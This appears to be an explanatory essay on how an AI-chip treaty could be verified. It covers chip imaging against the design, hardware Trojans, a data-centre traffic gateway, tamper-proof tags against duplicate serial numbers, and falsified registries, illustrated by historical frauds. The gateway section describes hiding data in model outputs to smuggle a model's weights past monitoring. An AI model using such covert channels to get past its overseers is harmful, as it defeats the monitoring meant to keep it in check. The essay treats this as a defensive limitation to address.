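1. The chip's designer discloses the code that describes what the circuit does, the netlist (a list of its logic gates and the connections between them) and the layout that the factory prints.
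2. Engineers from the inspecting party search the design for weaknesses, and the two sides agree on one version.
3. Inspectors themselves pick finished chips at random.
4. A laboratory removes each chip's layers one by one and images them with a scanning electron microscope.
5. Analysts compare the images with the agreed layout, then confirm that the layout produces the agreed netlist and nothing else.

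The industry already takes chips apart to investigate failures and settle intellectual property disputes, but Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to the design code among the problems that still need research. Disclosing the design of a leading AI chip is also a lot to ask, since it is a valuable secret. Baker and colleagues suggest the loss may be smaller than it looks, because much of this material has reportedly been stolen already.

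Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. If the factory altered every chip, imaging one is enough. If it altered a fraction *f*, a random sample of *n* chips contains at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of catching an alteration made to 1% of the chips, inspectors need to image about 300.

A factory that wants to alter only some of its chips generally needs a second set of masks, the templates for printing the circuit. Someone with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing mask, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A government could order the company to skip the approvals, but the people who normally give them might notice.

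### From 90 to 28 nanometres

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested this kind of inspection on four real chips. The chips came from manufacturing processes called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means a newer process with finer structures. One of the researchers had designed the chips and arranged their manufacture, so the team had both the chips and the design files.

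The researchers could not build Trojans into finished chips, so a "red team" altered the design files instead. It made ten changes per chip, 40 in total among 3.4 million standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that each carry out a logical operation. Four of the changes to each chip's file replaced a working cell with an empty filler cell, which made the real chip appear to contain logic added by the factory. The other six swapped in a different working cell. A "blue team" then had to find the differences between the files and the chips without knowing where they were.

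The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and took thousands of microscope images of the lowest layer, where the cells are. Software stitched the images together, lined them up with the design file and cut out each cell. It checked for added logic by looking for vias, the tiny vertical metal connections, in places where the file showed only filler, and for replaced cells by comparing each cell with another of the same declared type.

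| Process | Cells on the chip | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the newest chip, the 28-nanometre one. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, one speck could hide a whole row, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The researchers hoped to find the missed changes with cleaner laboratories, better microscopes and machine learning.

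Imaging is also slow. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three years to image an 800-square-millimetre AI chip, and a sample of 300 would take about a thousand microscope-years. Purpose-built microscopes would be faster, but newer chips have finer detail to capture. Inspectors might therefore image a few chips completely and only small areas of the rest, such as the circuit that reports the identifier. This would suit a search for an alteration made to every chip in the production run, but might miss an alteration made to only a few if it lies outside the chosen areas.

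### Cells that look the same

Three years later, another team reused the images to find out whether better microscopes would have solved the problem. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reduced each cell type to the positions of its vias and combined up to 50 copies of it to remove the noise. It then compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions.

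Each chip had some pairs of cells that were almost or completely indistinguishable. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with identical via patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none, though its closest pair was 97% alike. Most of the look-alikes were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish cells with identical via patterns.

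When Dorschel and colleagues also ran their new method on the original test, it found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the 2023 team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but on the 65-nanometre chip false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright spots as vias. The 2023 red team had placed its changes at random, whereas a knowledgeable attacker would choose replacement cells that look like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues also swapped two or three cells in the design files for a small open-source processor, which disabled the check that protects privileged memory. They did not manufacture the altered processor.

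Their remedy is to bar the nine cell types in the indistinguishable pairs. Doing this in the 28-nanometre design worsened its area, timing and power use by less than 0.05% each. The factory could still insert a barred cell, but that cell would no longer resemble the one it replaced. A treaty could require designers to exclude such cells before the two sides agree on a design.

The remedy works only against swapped standard cells. A factory can also change the doping, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts, without leaving an obvious trace in ordinary images. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes but is expensive to apply to a whole chip. Dorschel and colleagues left a fully malicious factory out of their study because they consider practical defences impossible against an attacker with essentially no restrictions. A factory under the host state's orders is close to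 being such an attacker.

Leading AI chips use much newer processes than 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart, though their images stop at 28 nanometres and include only one chip of that generation. A related question is whether designers can leave a factory no room to insert anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The contest took place before manufacture, so it doesn't show how well inspectors could detect a Trojan in a finished 7-nanometre chip.

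### When the designer is under the same orders

Matching a chip to its design provides little assurance if the design itself contains the Trojan. Most research sets that possibility aside. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was harmless, as did Dorschel and colleagues. Sisejkovic and colleagues trusted the design's owner and treated everyone else as a potential attacker. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that sends its own design to a foreign factory, but under a treaty the designer may belong to the same state as the factory.

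In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues rank the threat from 0 to 10 when dishonest people at different stages of production work together. For hardware Trojans, the designer, the integrator (who combines the parts of the design) and the manufacturer together score 10. Without the manufacturer the score falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. The scores only put threats in order, so they don't measure how much worse an 8 is than a 6.

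The designer matters more in this ranking because someone who knows the circuit can choose a very rare input to activate the Trojan. Rekhi and colleagues argue that the manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, which makes the change easier to find. The swaps that Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated add no circuitry, so the ranking may understate what a factory can do alone. Rekhi and colleagues also call testing a critical stage, because a compromised test house would let altered chips through.

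A host state that directs all of these firms is at the top of the scale. Its designer can plan the Trojan, its factory can build it and its test house can pass the chip. None of them has a commercial reason to expose the others. China could come close to this with Huawei and SMIC. The United States could direct Nvidia but not TSMC, which corresponds to the score of 8. It would still control the designer, which NIST ranks as more dangerous than the factory.

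Baker and colleagues wrote their report for this extreme case, in which designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all collude under government direction. Several of the security experts interviewed for it said this differed from the threats they usually study. The inspecting party then has to examine the chip's design as well as the chip. One method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit has certain properties. It takes a lot of work and is hard to apply to anything as complex as an entire AI chip, although Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the work.

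Many of their interviewees favoured putting a chip's security functions in a separate block that does nothing else, which would give inspectors less to check. Nvidia's leading chips lack such a block. If the block also reported the chip's identifier, engineers could try to prove its design correct, and laboratories could image it in much less time than the whole chip. But Baker and colleagues warn that the block could be a decoy, so inspectors would also have to check how it connects to the rest of the chip. Even if the block were sound, the factory could have kept a copy of the secret it installed there.

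### Understated performance

A chip's data sheet may understate its speed even if the chip contains no Trojan and its layout matches the design. Inspectors can measure the speed, but this shows only that the chip can run at least that fast. The maker may have limited the speed in a way that the owner can later reverse.

Images of the chip can supply an upper limit:

peak operations per second = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

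Suppose the images show 250,000 arithmetic units, each able to do two operations per cycle, and the chip can run at 1.8 billion cycles per second. Its peak would be 900 trillion operations per second. If the maker declared 450 trillion, it would have to explain what prevents the chip from reaching the higher figure. The gap wouldn't prove cheating, since chip makers have good reasons to switch off faulty units. A cautious treaty would still count the chip at 900 trillion until the maker showed that the restriction was permanent. The clock speed is the least certain part of this calculation, because inspectors can't read it off an image and must work out what the circuit, power supply and cooling would allow.

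Baker and colleagues recommend further checks for an inspecting party that has to use chips of the same type as the host state's. It can run the same program on its own hardware, which limits how far a Trojan can change the results. It can also model the chip's behaviour from physical measurements or imitate the chip in software, although one expert estimated that software imitation would take around 10,000 times as much computing. In a working data centre, sensors could reveal chips that draw more power than their declared work needs. These checks could expose some hidden capacity, but they have error margins. Baker and colleagues consider external sensors best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

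### No single technique is enough

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), the most recent survey of the field, covers the whole process from design to manufacture and concludes that no single existing technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do most harm. Neutral third parties would do the verifying, and the companies would share data in ways that protect their secrets.

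The threats in the survey include malicious design blocks bought from outside suppliers, changes to doping, and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside the package. The risk of a swap is a reason to sample finished products. If inspectors image bare silicon at the factory and the host state swaps it during packaging, the images will be accurate but won't show the silicon in the finished chip.

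Checking some chips more strictly than others works less well for a treaty than for a company. A company can spend most of its inspection budget on the processors in its most sensitive equipment. In a treaty's chip count, accountable chips of the same speed all add the same capacity, and a host state would put its altered chips wherever the checks were lightest. The strictest checks could instead go to the parts of each design that affect the count, such as the identifier circuit and the arithmetic units.

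Finding a flaw late is also expensive, because most hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

### Checking the traffic without trusting the chips

Another approach is to monitor the data going in and out of the data centre, which doesn't require trusting the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway through which all of a data centre's outside traffic must pass. The gateway computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the data. The inspecting party receives and timestamps the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.

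Later, the inspecting party picks some of the hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there check the data against the hashes and rerun the declared calculations without showing the data to the inspectors. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of including a false one.

An ordinary gateway would bring back the original problem, because both sides would have to trust the processor inside it. The inspecting party would worry that the processor hid traffic, and the host state would worry that it leaked secrets. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this with passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre into two copies. Each side uses its own equipment to check the output of processors it doesn't trust. The host state, for example, receives a copy of everything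 sent to the inspecting party and can confirm that it contains only hashes.

The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic where someone could hide a message. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can choose the result, and each can check that the gateway used it.

Some hidden messages could still get through. Repeating an AI calculation can give slightly different results, so an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or piece of a word) a model produces. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues expect exactly repeatable calculations to prevent most of this leakage. They have simulated parts of the system but still have to build and test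 the device. The design also depends on physical monitoring to ensure the data centre has no other connection.

With this approach, inspectors at a declared site could count the processors by hand and check the work through the gateway, so they would not need to trust the chips' identifier circuits. They would still need to know the chips' real speed. If a chip is twice as fast as declared, the operator can account for all of its declared capacity and use the other half of its real capacity for a secret calculation inside the building. The gateway makes it harder to get the results out, but Cankaya and colleagues rely on other measures to detect the calculation itself, such as monitoring the network inside the data centre.

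They also exclude undeclared computing resources from their scope, and imaging can't find those. To find missing chips, Baker and colleagues propose using unique, hard-to-fake identifiers to check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction.

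## Duplicate identifiers and tags the host state cannot copy

A random check works only if each identifier belongs to one chip. A counterfeiter who copies a genuine serial number onto a fake creates a duplicate, and companies look for duplicates. The European Union's system for prescription medicines, in use since 2019, gives each pack its own code. The pharmacist scans the pack before handing it over, which marks the code as used, and a second scan raises an alarm. Systems for longer-lived goods flag a number that appears in two distant places within an hour, or a warranty claim on an item that somebody else has already registered.

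All of these methods work only if someone scans both copies, as buyers in trade tend to do. Under a treaty, the host state could have its factory give two chips the same identifier, then declare one and send the other to a building that no inspector visits. The declared chip would pass every check because nobody would scan its duplicate.

### The Portuguese banknotes of 1925

In the best-known fraud of this kind, a genuine manufacturer made the duplicates. Artur Alves Reis, a Portuguese businessman with a conviction for embezzlement, forged a contract authorising him to have banknotes printed for the colony of Angola. His Dutch partner, Karel Marang, took the papers to Waterlow & Sons, the London firm that had printed Portugal's 500-escudo notes. According to *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, a history by the auction house Spink, Marang told the firm's chairman, Sir William Waterlow, that the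 matter was highly confidential and that his syndicate would overprint the notes with the word "ANGOLA" after delivery.

Waterlow printed 200,000 notes from the plates it had used for the real ones, and the first reached Marang in February 1925. Reis had worked out the numbering by studying notes in circulation, but he made some mistakes and held back 90,000 notes because their numbers matched no genuine note. When Marang ordered another 380,000 in July, Sir William noticed that the numbers repeated those already issued, but he received a forged letter saying this was intentional.

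The Bank of Portugal was poorly equipped to notice duplicate numbers because, as Wigan (2004) records in *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis*, it had no department for preventing them. When a suspicious bank manager sent in one of Reis's notes, the Bank replied that it was perfectly good. The note was genuine in the sense that the right firm had printed it from the right plates.

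Accounts differ on how the fraud came to light. Spink says a teller at a moneychanger's in Porto became suspicious because so many brand-new notes were out of numerical order. Wigan credits a newspaper campaign against the bank that Reis had founded, which prompted a counterfeiting expert to investigate. Booker, writing for the Algarve History Association, mentions a cashier who noticed two identical notes by chance in October. All three agree that repeated numbers proved the fraud. Over a weekend in December, a team led by the Bank's governor searched the stocks of new notes in Porto and found four pairs with matching numbers.

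The Bank then recalled every note of that design. It had issued 600,000, and by the first deadline the public had handed in 715,577. The final count of illicit notes was 209,718.

A treaty inspector would have none of the advantages that eventually exposed Reis. The Bank was the victim, so it wanted the truth once it had reason to be suspicious. Reis had to spend the notes to benefit from them, so the copies circulated alongside the originals. The recall worked because people who held the notes wanted their money back, whereas the operators of a secret data centre would not hand in their chips.

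A government that issues documents does not need to forge them. In September 2018, British police named two suspects in the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The men had travelled on genuine Russian passports as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, which the police believed were aliases. The investigative group Bellingcat later identified them as Russian military intelligence officers, which Russia denied. Because the passports were genuine, a border officer could not have detected an alias by examining them. Bellingcat's evidence came from leaked records, in which the two passport numbers were three apart and "Petrov" had no history before 2009.

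### A ban on untagged items

Arms control experts worked on this problem in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing limits on mobile missiles. One sighting proves a violation of a complete ban like the INF Treaty's, but not of a limit of, say, 1,000 missiles. Inspectors who find 30 missiles at one site in January and 40 at another in June can't tell whether they have counted some of them twice.

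Fetter and Garwin, in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), proposed making exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons and fixing one to each weapon. The limit then becomes a ban on untagged items, so a single untagged missile found anywhere is evidence of a violation. In *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement* (2001), Garwin compares this to number plates, which let a police officer check any car without accounting for the rest, whereas the only way to count a country's cars without plates would be to bring them all to a few fields at once and make sure that none remained elsewhere.

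Fetter and Garwin list nine requirements for a tagging system, of which three concern cheating:

- **Copying.** The host state must not be able to copy a tag without detection, or it could make extra tags to cover extra weapons.
- **Spoofing.** Nobody should be able to make the reader register a valid tag where there is none, for example by relaying its signal to a real tag somewhere else. An inspector who can touch the tag avoids most of this problem. A remote reading needs to include coded information about place and time.
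- **Moving.** The host state must not be able to transfer a tag to another weapon unnoticed. The tag may come off, provided that it shows that someone has removed it.

In their worked example, a state has placed 100 untagged missiles in an area where tagged ones are allowed. Each inspection covers 1% of the area, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a given missile within the part they search. The chance of finding a particular untagged missile in one inspection is therefore 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, regardless of how many legal missiles are in the area. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 82%. Over two years with four inspections a year, that chance falls to 0.998<sup>800</sup>, or 20%, so inspectors have about an 80% chance of finding at least one.

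The result depends on the missiles being spread out. If all 100 stood together in 1% of the area, each inspection would have a 1% chance of choosing the right place, and eight inspections would find them about 8% of the time. AI chips are most useful in large clusters, so the 8% figure is the better guide to a search for a hidden data centre. The earlier result applies better to undeclared chips scattered among declared ones.

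Tags also don't help inspectors find a stockpile they never get near. Fetter and Garwin argue that tags still make a hidden missile stockpile expensive, because the state can't use declared factories, test ranges or repair shops for untagged missiles and has to build a second, secret set. That burden would be lighter for chips, because a hidden cluster needs a building, electricity, cooling and a few technicians, while a missile force needs crews, exercises and test flights. The state would still have trouble getting hidden chips into a declared repair shop, unless they carried the identifiers of declared chips.

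Fetter and Garwin doubt that inspectors will often find an untagged weapon, even at sites they can visit, because a state with something to hide can delay or refuse the visit. They foresee that the world will come to accept only an untagged weapon as proof of cheating, even though the host state can prevent anyone from seeing one. Inspectors would usually have to act on weaker evidence, such as a refused visit or a convoy suddenly leaving the site.

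### Why duplicates are harder to find

If inspectors have no list of where each number belongs, one reading of a duplicate reveals nothing. They have to read both chips of a pair. Suppose that they read a random share *f* of all the chips at the sites they can visit. They read any one chip with probability *f*, and both members of a pair with probability *f* × *f* = *f*<sup>2</sup>. For *N* illegal chips, the chances of detecting the violation are:

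untagged chips: 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>

duplicates: 1 − (1 − *f*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>

| Share of chips read | 1,000 untagged chips | 1,000 duplicate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1% | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 5% | practically certain | 92% |
| 100%, at the same time | certain | certain |
| Any share, illegal chips at uninspected sites | 0% | 0% |

To have a 95% chance of detecting illegal chips, inspectors need to read about 0.3% of all chips if the illegal ones are untagged and 5.5% if they carry duplicate identifiers. In a national stock of one million chips, that means reading about 3,000 chips in the first case and 55,000 in the second.

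*Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) works through an example in which a state is allowed 20,000 tanks across 50 sites. The state adds 10% more and paints them with numbers already in use elsewhere. Each week, inspectors visit two sites and read the numbers on a tenth of the tanks at each. They have a 1.4% chance of seeing the same number twice in any one week and about a 50% chance over a year. If the permitted tanks instead carried tags the state could not copy, the extra tanks would be untagged, and a visit to one site would have a 98% chance of exposing the violation.

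The Portuguese fraud was easier to uncover because it was so large. If the 210,000 duplicates had been mixed evenly with the 600,000 genuine notes, a search of about 3,500 notes, less than half a per cent of the total, would on average have found four pairs with matching serial numbers.

Inspectors are more likely to find duplicates if they keep their old readings. If they read 1% of the chips in each of five months and compare numbers only within the month, they have a 39% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 duplicate pairs. If they choose different chips each month and compare all the readings, they cover 5% of the chips and the chance rises to 92%. Comparing readings from different months might cause false alarms for tanks, since a tank seen in one town in January may have driven to another by May. Chips in a declared data centre seldom move, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues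 requires notice and approval when they do, so a number that appears at two sites with no approved transfer between them would be hard to explain.

A register that lists the location of every number helps much more. If inspectors at one data centre read a number that belongs to another, that single reading is enough to tell them something is wrong, and the 10% in the table goes back to over 99.99%. The host state could keep both twins in the building where the number belongs, but inspectors could then count more chips there than the register lists. Garwin suggests also checking in the other direction, by picking a random line from the list and asking to see the item. That finds missing items but not duplicates, since every line would have a chip to match it, so inspectors also need to start from chips they choose themselves.

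This advantage lasts only as long as the host state can't rewrite the list while inspectors are on their way, which depends on who controls the registry. It also pushes the twins out of declared sites. Increasing *f* is useless outside them, and so is reading every chip in the country at the same moment, as in the Portuguese recall, because the host state would decide which chips took part.

If a defector or a smuggling case reveals a hidden chip with no tag, the chip is evidence by itself. But if it carries a valid number, the host state can reply that it is the declared chip and that someone moved it without permission. The inspecting party then has to get to the registered location quickly and check whether a chip with that number is still there. This rush is unnecessary if the host state can't copy the tags.

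### Tags made by the inspecting party

The simplest way to stop the host state from issuing two identical tags is to have the inspecting party make them. Fetter and Garwin propose this, and would have the inspecting party hide subtle features in the tags, such as an altered mix of isotopes in one part or apparently random flaws in the printing. Inspectors would occasionally take a few tags back to a laboratory to check for these features. A forger could never be sure of having copied them all, and the inspecting party could change the design at intervals. Before the treaty took effect, the inspecting party could offer a prize to anyone who defeated the tags.

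The host state worries that a foreign device inside its facilities could spy on them. Fetter and Garwin suggest supplying twice as many tags as needed, so that the host state can take apart a random half and confirm that they contain no transmitters or cameras. It couldn't rule out every secret feature, but the features that prevent forgery are harmless. This should suit chips reasonably well if the tag is a passive mark, but a data centre operator would be far more reluctant to accept foreign electronics next to its processors.

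Fetter and Garwin would let the host state attach the tags if the tags were good enough. The state might then keep some in reserve and attach them to whichever items the inspectors were about to see, so Fetter and Garwin want tags that can be attached only for a short time after issue, or that show how long they have been in place. Alternatively, inspectors could attach the tags themselves. If tagging a chip took five minutes, tagging the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 would occupy about 250 people full time. That is a lot for an inspectorate, but the cost would be small compared with the value of the chips.

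Fetter and Garwin thought it acceptable for a tag to cost a few per cent of the weapon's price. For an H100 at $31,000, 3% is about $930, far more than a printed or painted mark should cost.

### Patterns that the maker cannot repeat

The host state can copy a tag made abroad if it learns the secrets in it. Another kind of tag uses a pattern so irregular that even its maker couldn't produce it twice. This pattern can be public, as long as the inspecting party recorded it at enrolment with its own instruments.

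The most thoroughly tested example is the reflective particle tag, which Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). It is a patch of clear plastic containing tiny, scattered flakes of a shiny iron mineral. A reading device lights the patch from 20 angles in turn and photographs the reflections. A forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of every flake.

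*Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994) describes tests that a contractor ran for the US Defense Nuclear Agency between 1989 and 1993. After a first operational trial in November 1990, Sandia changed the tag's plastic to one that cures under an ultraviolet lamp. The new version was simpler to apply, gave brighter reflections and was harder to tamper with, and a second trial in 1992 confirmed the improvement. The engineers set the pass mark so that the final reader should wrongly reject a genuine tag, or wrongly accept a false one, less than once in a million readings. Even at that rate, reading 5.9 million chips once could produce up to six false alarms, each of which would look like a treaty violation until someone rechecked it.

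Other systems used patterns already present in the object. One sent ultrasound into the fibreglass or graphite composite of a missile casing and recorded the echoes from its internal structure. Every sample gave a different pattern, and the system very rarely confused two of them. But it rejected genuine samples too often, because a small error in placing the scanner changed the result, and nobody knew whether the pattern would stay the same for years. The laboratory that had developed the system recommended putting it into storage.

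Surface texture could also serve as a tag. Fetter and Garwin imagined drilling a shallow hole in a tank turret, recording the roughness at the bottom and protecting it with a screw cap. Hill and colleagues assessed a related system that photographed the surface of a printed label through a microscope. The inspector compared the images by eye, and they recommended an objective method because the differences could be very slight. An inspector's judgement would also be poor evidence against a government that disputed it.

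A chip's electrical behaviour provides a third kind of pattern, because no two transistors are exactly alike. When certain memory cells receive power, for instance, each settles at 0 or 1 according to tiny imbalances between its transistors, and most of them settle the same way each time. The resulting string of bits is a fingerprint that the factory can't set. Engineers call a circuit built to use such differences a physical unclonable function. It needs no added tag, and a computer can read it without anyone opening the server.

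Physically unclonable functions can be cloned, despite their name. In 2013, researchers in Berlin led by Clemens Helfmeier used a focused ion beam to alter one chip's memory cells so that it reproduced another chip's start-up pattern. This is slow laboratory work done one chip at a time, so cloning thousands would be expensive. A host state that controls the design could more cheaply add a circuit that reports a stored pattern to the inspector in place of the measured one. To rule this out, inspectors would have to image that part of the chip, with all the difficulties of checking a chip against its design. They can avoid the problem by using a pattern that they photograph with their own camera.

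Temperature makes both kinds of reading difficult. Hill and colleagues tested a tag made of several diodes, which returned a characteristic radio signal when the reader sent out microwaves. The signal shifted so much with temperature that none of the comparison methods they tried could handle the change. Chip designers can now use error correction that tolerates some changed bits, but AI processors run hot and age, so an inspectorate would need to know the error rate on real ones after several years of use.

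### The buddy tag

Nuclear weapons laboratories dislike attaching anything to a warhead, for safety and secrecy reasons. In the early 1990s, Sandia proposed leaving the tag off the weapon. Each side would receive one "buddy tag" per declared warhead and keep it near the warhead. When the inspecting party announced a visit, all traffic in and out of the site would stop. The host state would then have to present as many tags as there were warheads on the site, and a motion sensor in each tag would show whether anyone had moved it since the announcement.

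Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016), in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, describe a state that declares a total of 50 warheads at two sites but has 60. It has only 50 tags, so at least one site must have too few, and the state can't bring tags over from the other site in time. If the inspectors choose a site with a shortage, they discover the violation without identifying any warheads.

Counting tags makes duplicate serial numbers on chips irrelevant, because inspectors compare the number of chips with the number of tags, and any chip without a tag is excess. The tags must still be impossible to copy, so the designers planned to put a patch of reflective particles on each one.

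A known gap in the concept is that the host state could replace real warheads with mock-ups and move the real ones elsewhere without changing the count. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, suggest sealing the containers or measuring radiation from a random sample, but both give up some of the privacy that made the idea attractive. Substitution is less of a problem with chips because an inspector, who can't test a warhead by using it, can ask for a processor to run a calculation and time the answer.

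The small size of chips is a bigger obstacle. Sandia first designed the buddy tag for missiles, so inspectors needed to search only buildings large enough to hold a missile. DeLand and colleagues point out that warheads would fit in many more rooms, which makes inspections more intrusive and the site harder to seal. Their project did not examine how to seal it. Loose chips fit in a pocket, so sealing a site that holds them would be close to hopeless. Chips that are installed and running are easier to keep in place, because removing thousands of them takes time and interrupts work that inspectors can monitor.

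The prototype was at an early stage when the project ended. The team had not yet checked it against its own requirements or let specialists try to defeat it. It had to signal any movement of more than a metre and ignore anything under 75 centimetres, limits that DeLand and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. In the project slides *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, Glaser (2021) describes first trials of the motion detector against industrial background noise. He asks for more trials with slower vibrations and for tests of the smallest movement it can detect. Fans and pumps would make a data centre a demanding place to use the detector.

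The motion sensor cost $8,600 in 2016, and the custom-made metal case cost about the same. Together they cost more than half the price of an H100, which is too expensive for one tag per chip. One tag for a rack of 72 such chips would add less than 1% to their price. A reviewer of the project proposed using satellite navigation receivers instead, at under $20 each, since the tag only has to prove that it did not come from another site many kilometres away. But these receivers work poorly indoors, and the United States and China each run one of the main satellite systems, so one side would be relying on the other's signals or on a third party's.

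### Fixing the tag to the silicon

Even a perfect tag fails if the owner can move the tagged part to another item. Fetter and Garwin give the example of a tag that can't be removed from a tank's fender. The owner can unbolt the fender and attach it to one tank after another to get them past the inspectors. They would tag the turret instead, because it is hard to remove or hide and makes up a large part of the tank's value. A limit on turrets then amounts to a limit on tanks.

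The processor in an AI chip is a thin piece of silicon, often joined to stacks of memory on a common base. This package may have a metal lid, and it sits on a circuit board under a cooler, inside a server. A tag on the server stays with the server when someone changes the boards, and a tag on the lid stays with the lid. Only the processor does the calculations, so it is the part a cheating state would want to keep. Some packages, including Huawei's Ascend 910C, contain two processors, and each would need its own tag.

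The diode tags that Hill and colleagues tested show how hard it is to combine a clear signal with a firm attachment. The tags worked better on a ceramic backing, but someone might have been able to move the backing to another object. Gluing the diodes directly to the object made them harder to transfer but weakened their response.

One solution is to make the joint part of the pattern. Fetter and Garwin suggest gluing the tag on and then recording an ultrasound image of the whole assembly, so that anyone who separates the parts destroys the match. Chip makers already use acoustic microscopes to look for gaps beneath the silicon, and an image of the bond between the processor and its base might serve the same purpose. A reflective patch could also run across the edge between the processor and the base. Inspectors would have to record the pattern after attaching the tag. When Hill and colleagues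 tested adhesive tape with reflective particles, pictures taken before it was stuck down matched later readings less well than pictures taken afterwards.

Unlike missile and canister tags, a patch on an AI chip must not block the flow of heat to a cooler, and it has to survive years of warming and cooling without clouding or cracking. If it lies under the cooler, inspectors can read it only by switching off the server and taking it apart, so they could check only a small sample. Fetter and Garwin recommend a similar approach for artillery, in which inspectors look quickly at the painted number on every gun and examine a few guns closely. For chips, inspectors could read the electrical fingerprint of every chip and closely examine the patches on a sample, which would show whether the circuits behind the fingerprints had given true readings.

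Before relying on such a system, the parties would need to test it on several thousand working processors, including some that undergo normal repairs. They would also need to give a well-equipped team the maker's full knowledge of the chip and have the team try to move a tag from one processor to another.

Factories could add tags during packaging, while the silicon is still exposed and inspectors are present to count it. Inspectors would have to visit data centres one by one to tag the millions of AI chips already in servers. The ban on untagged chips could begin only after they had finished, because before then the owner of an untagged chip could say that nobody had come to tag it yet.

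## Altered registry entries and what several registries can detect

After reading a chip's tag, inspectors still have to look up the chip in the registry, which the host state may control. A government that wants to move a working chip from a declared data centre to a secret one can list it in the registry as destroyed, so that inspectors stop asking for it. Officials can falsify the record in four ways.

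| Falsification | In the example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False entry at the start | On 3 March, the day the chip leaves, an official records it as destroyed | Evidence from outside the registry, such as the lack of any remains |
| Later edit | The chip leaves in March, but the registry still lists it as in service. When inspectors announce a visit in June, an official changes the March entry to "destroyed" | A copy of the registry made before the edit |
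| Deletion | The registry lists the chip as destroyed on 3 March, but also contains a repair record from 20 March. An official deletes the repair record | A copy made before the deletion |
| Different versions for different readers | Inspectors see "destroyed", while the chip's maker, which supplies spare parts, sees "in service" | Readers who compare what they have seen |

In the last three cases, a conflicting record exists or once existed, so a reader who kept a copy or saw the other version can expose the conflict. Comparing copies cannot expose an entry that was false from the start, because every copy contains the same false information.

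### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

In January 2019, investigators from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which coordinates drug testing in sport internationally, collected a database from a Moscow laboratory that tested athletes for banned drugs. Somebody had altered it in the preceding weeks to hide evidence of doping. According to a WADA legal note (WADA, 2021), Russia had run a centralised scheme from at least 2011 to 2015 in which the laboratory reported positive samples as clean.

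The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* describes how Russian officials hid suspected doping, based on an investigation by the law professor Richard McLaren. When a first test suggested doping, a go-between found out from RUSADA, the Russian Anti-Doping Agency, whose sample it was. A deputy sports minister then decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he did, the laboratory stopped testing the sample, reported a negative result to WADA's international database and falsified its own database to match.

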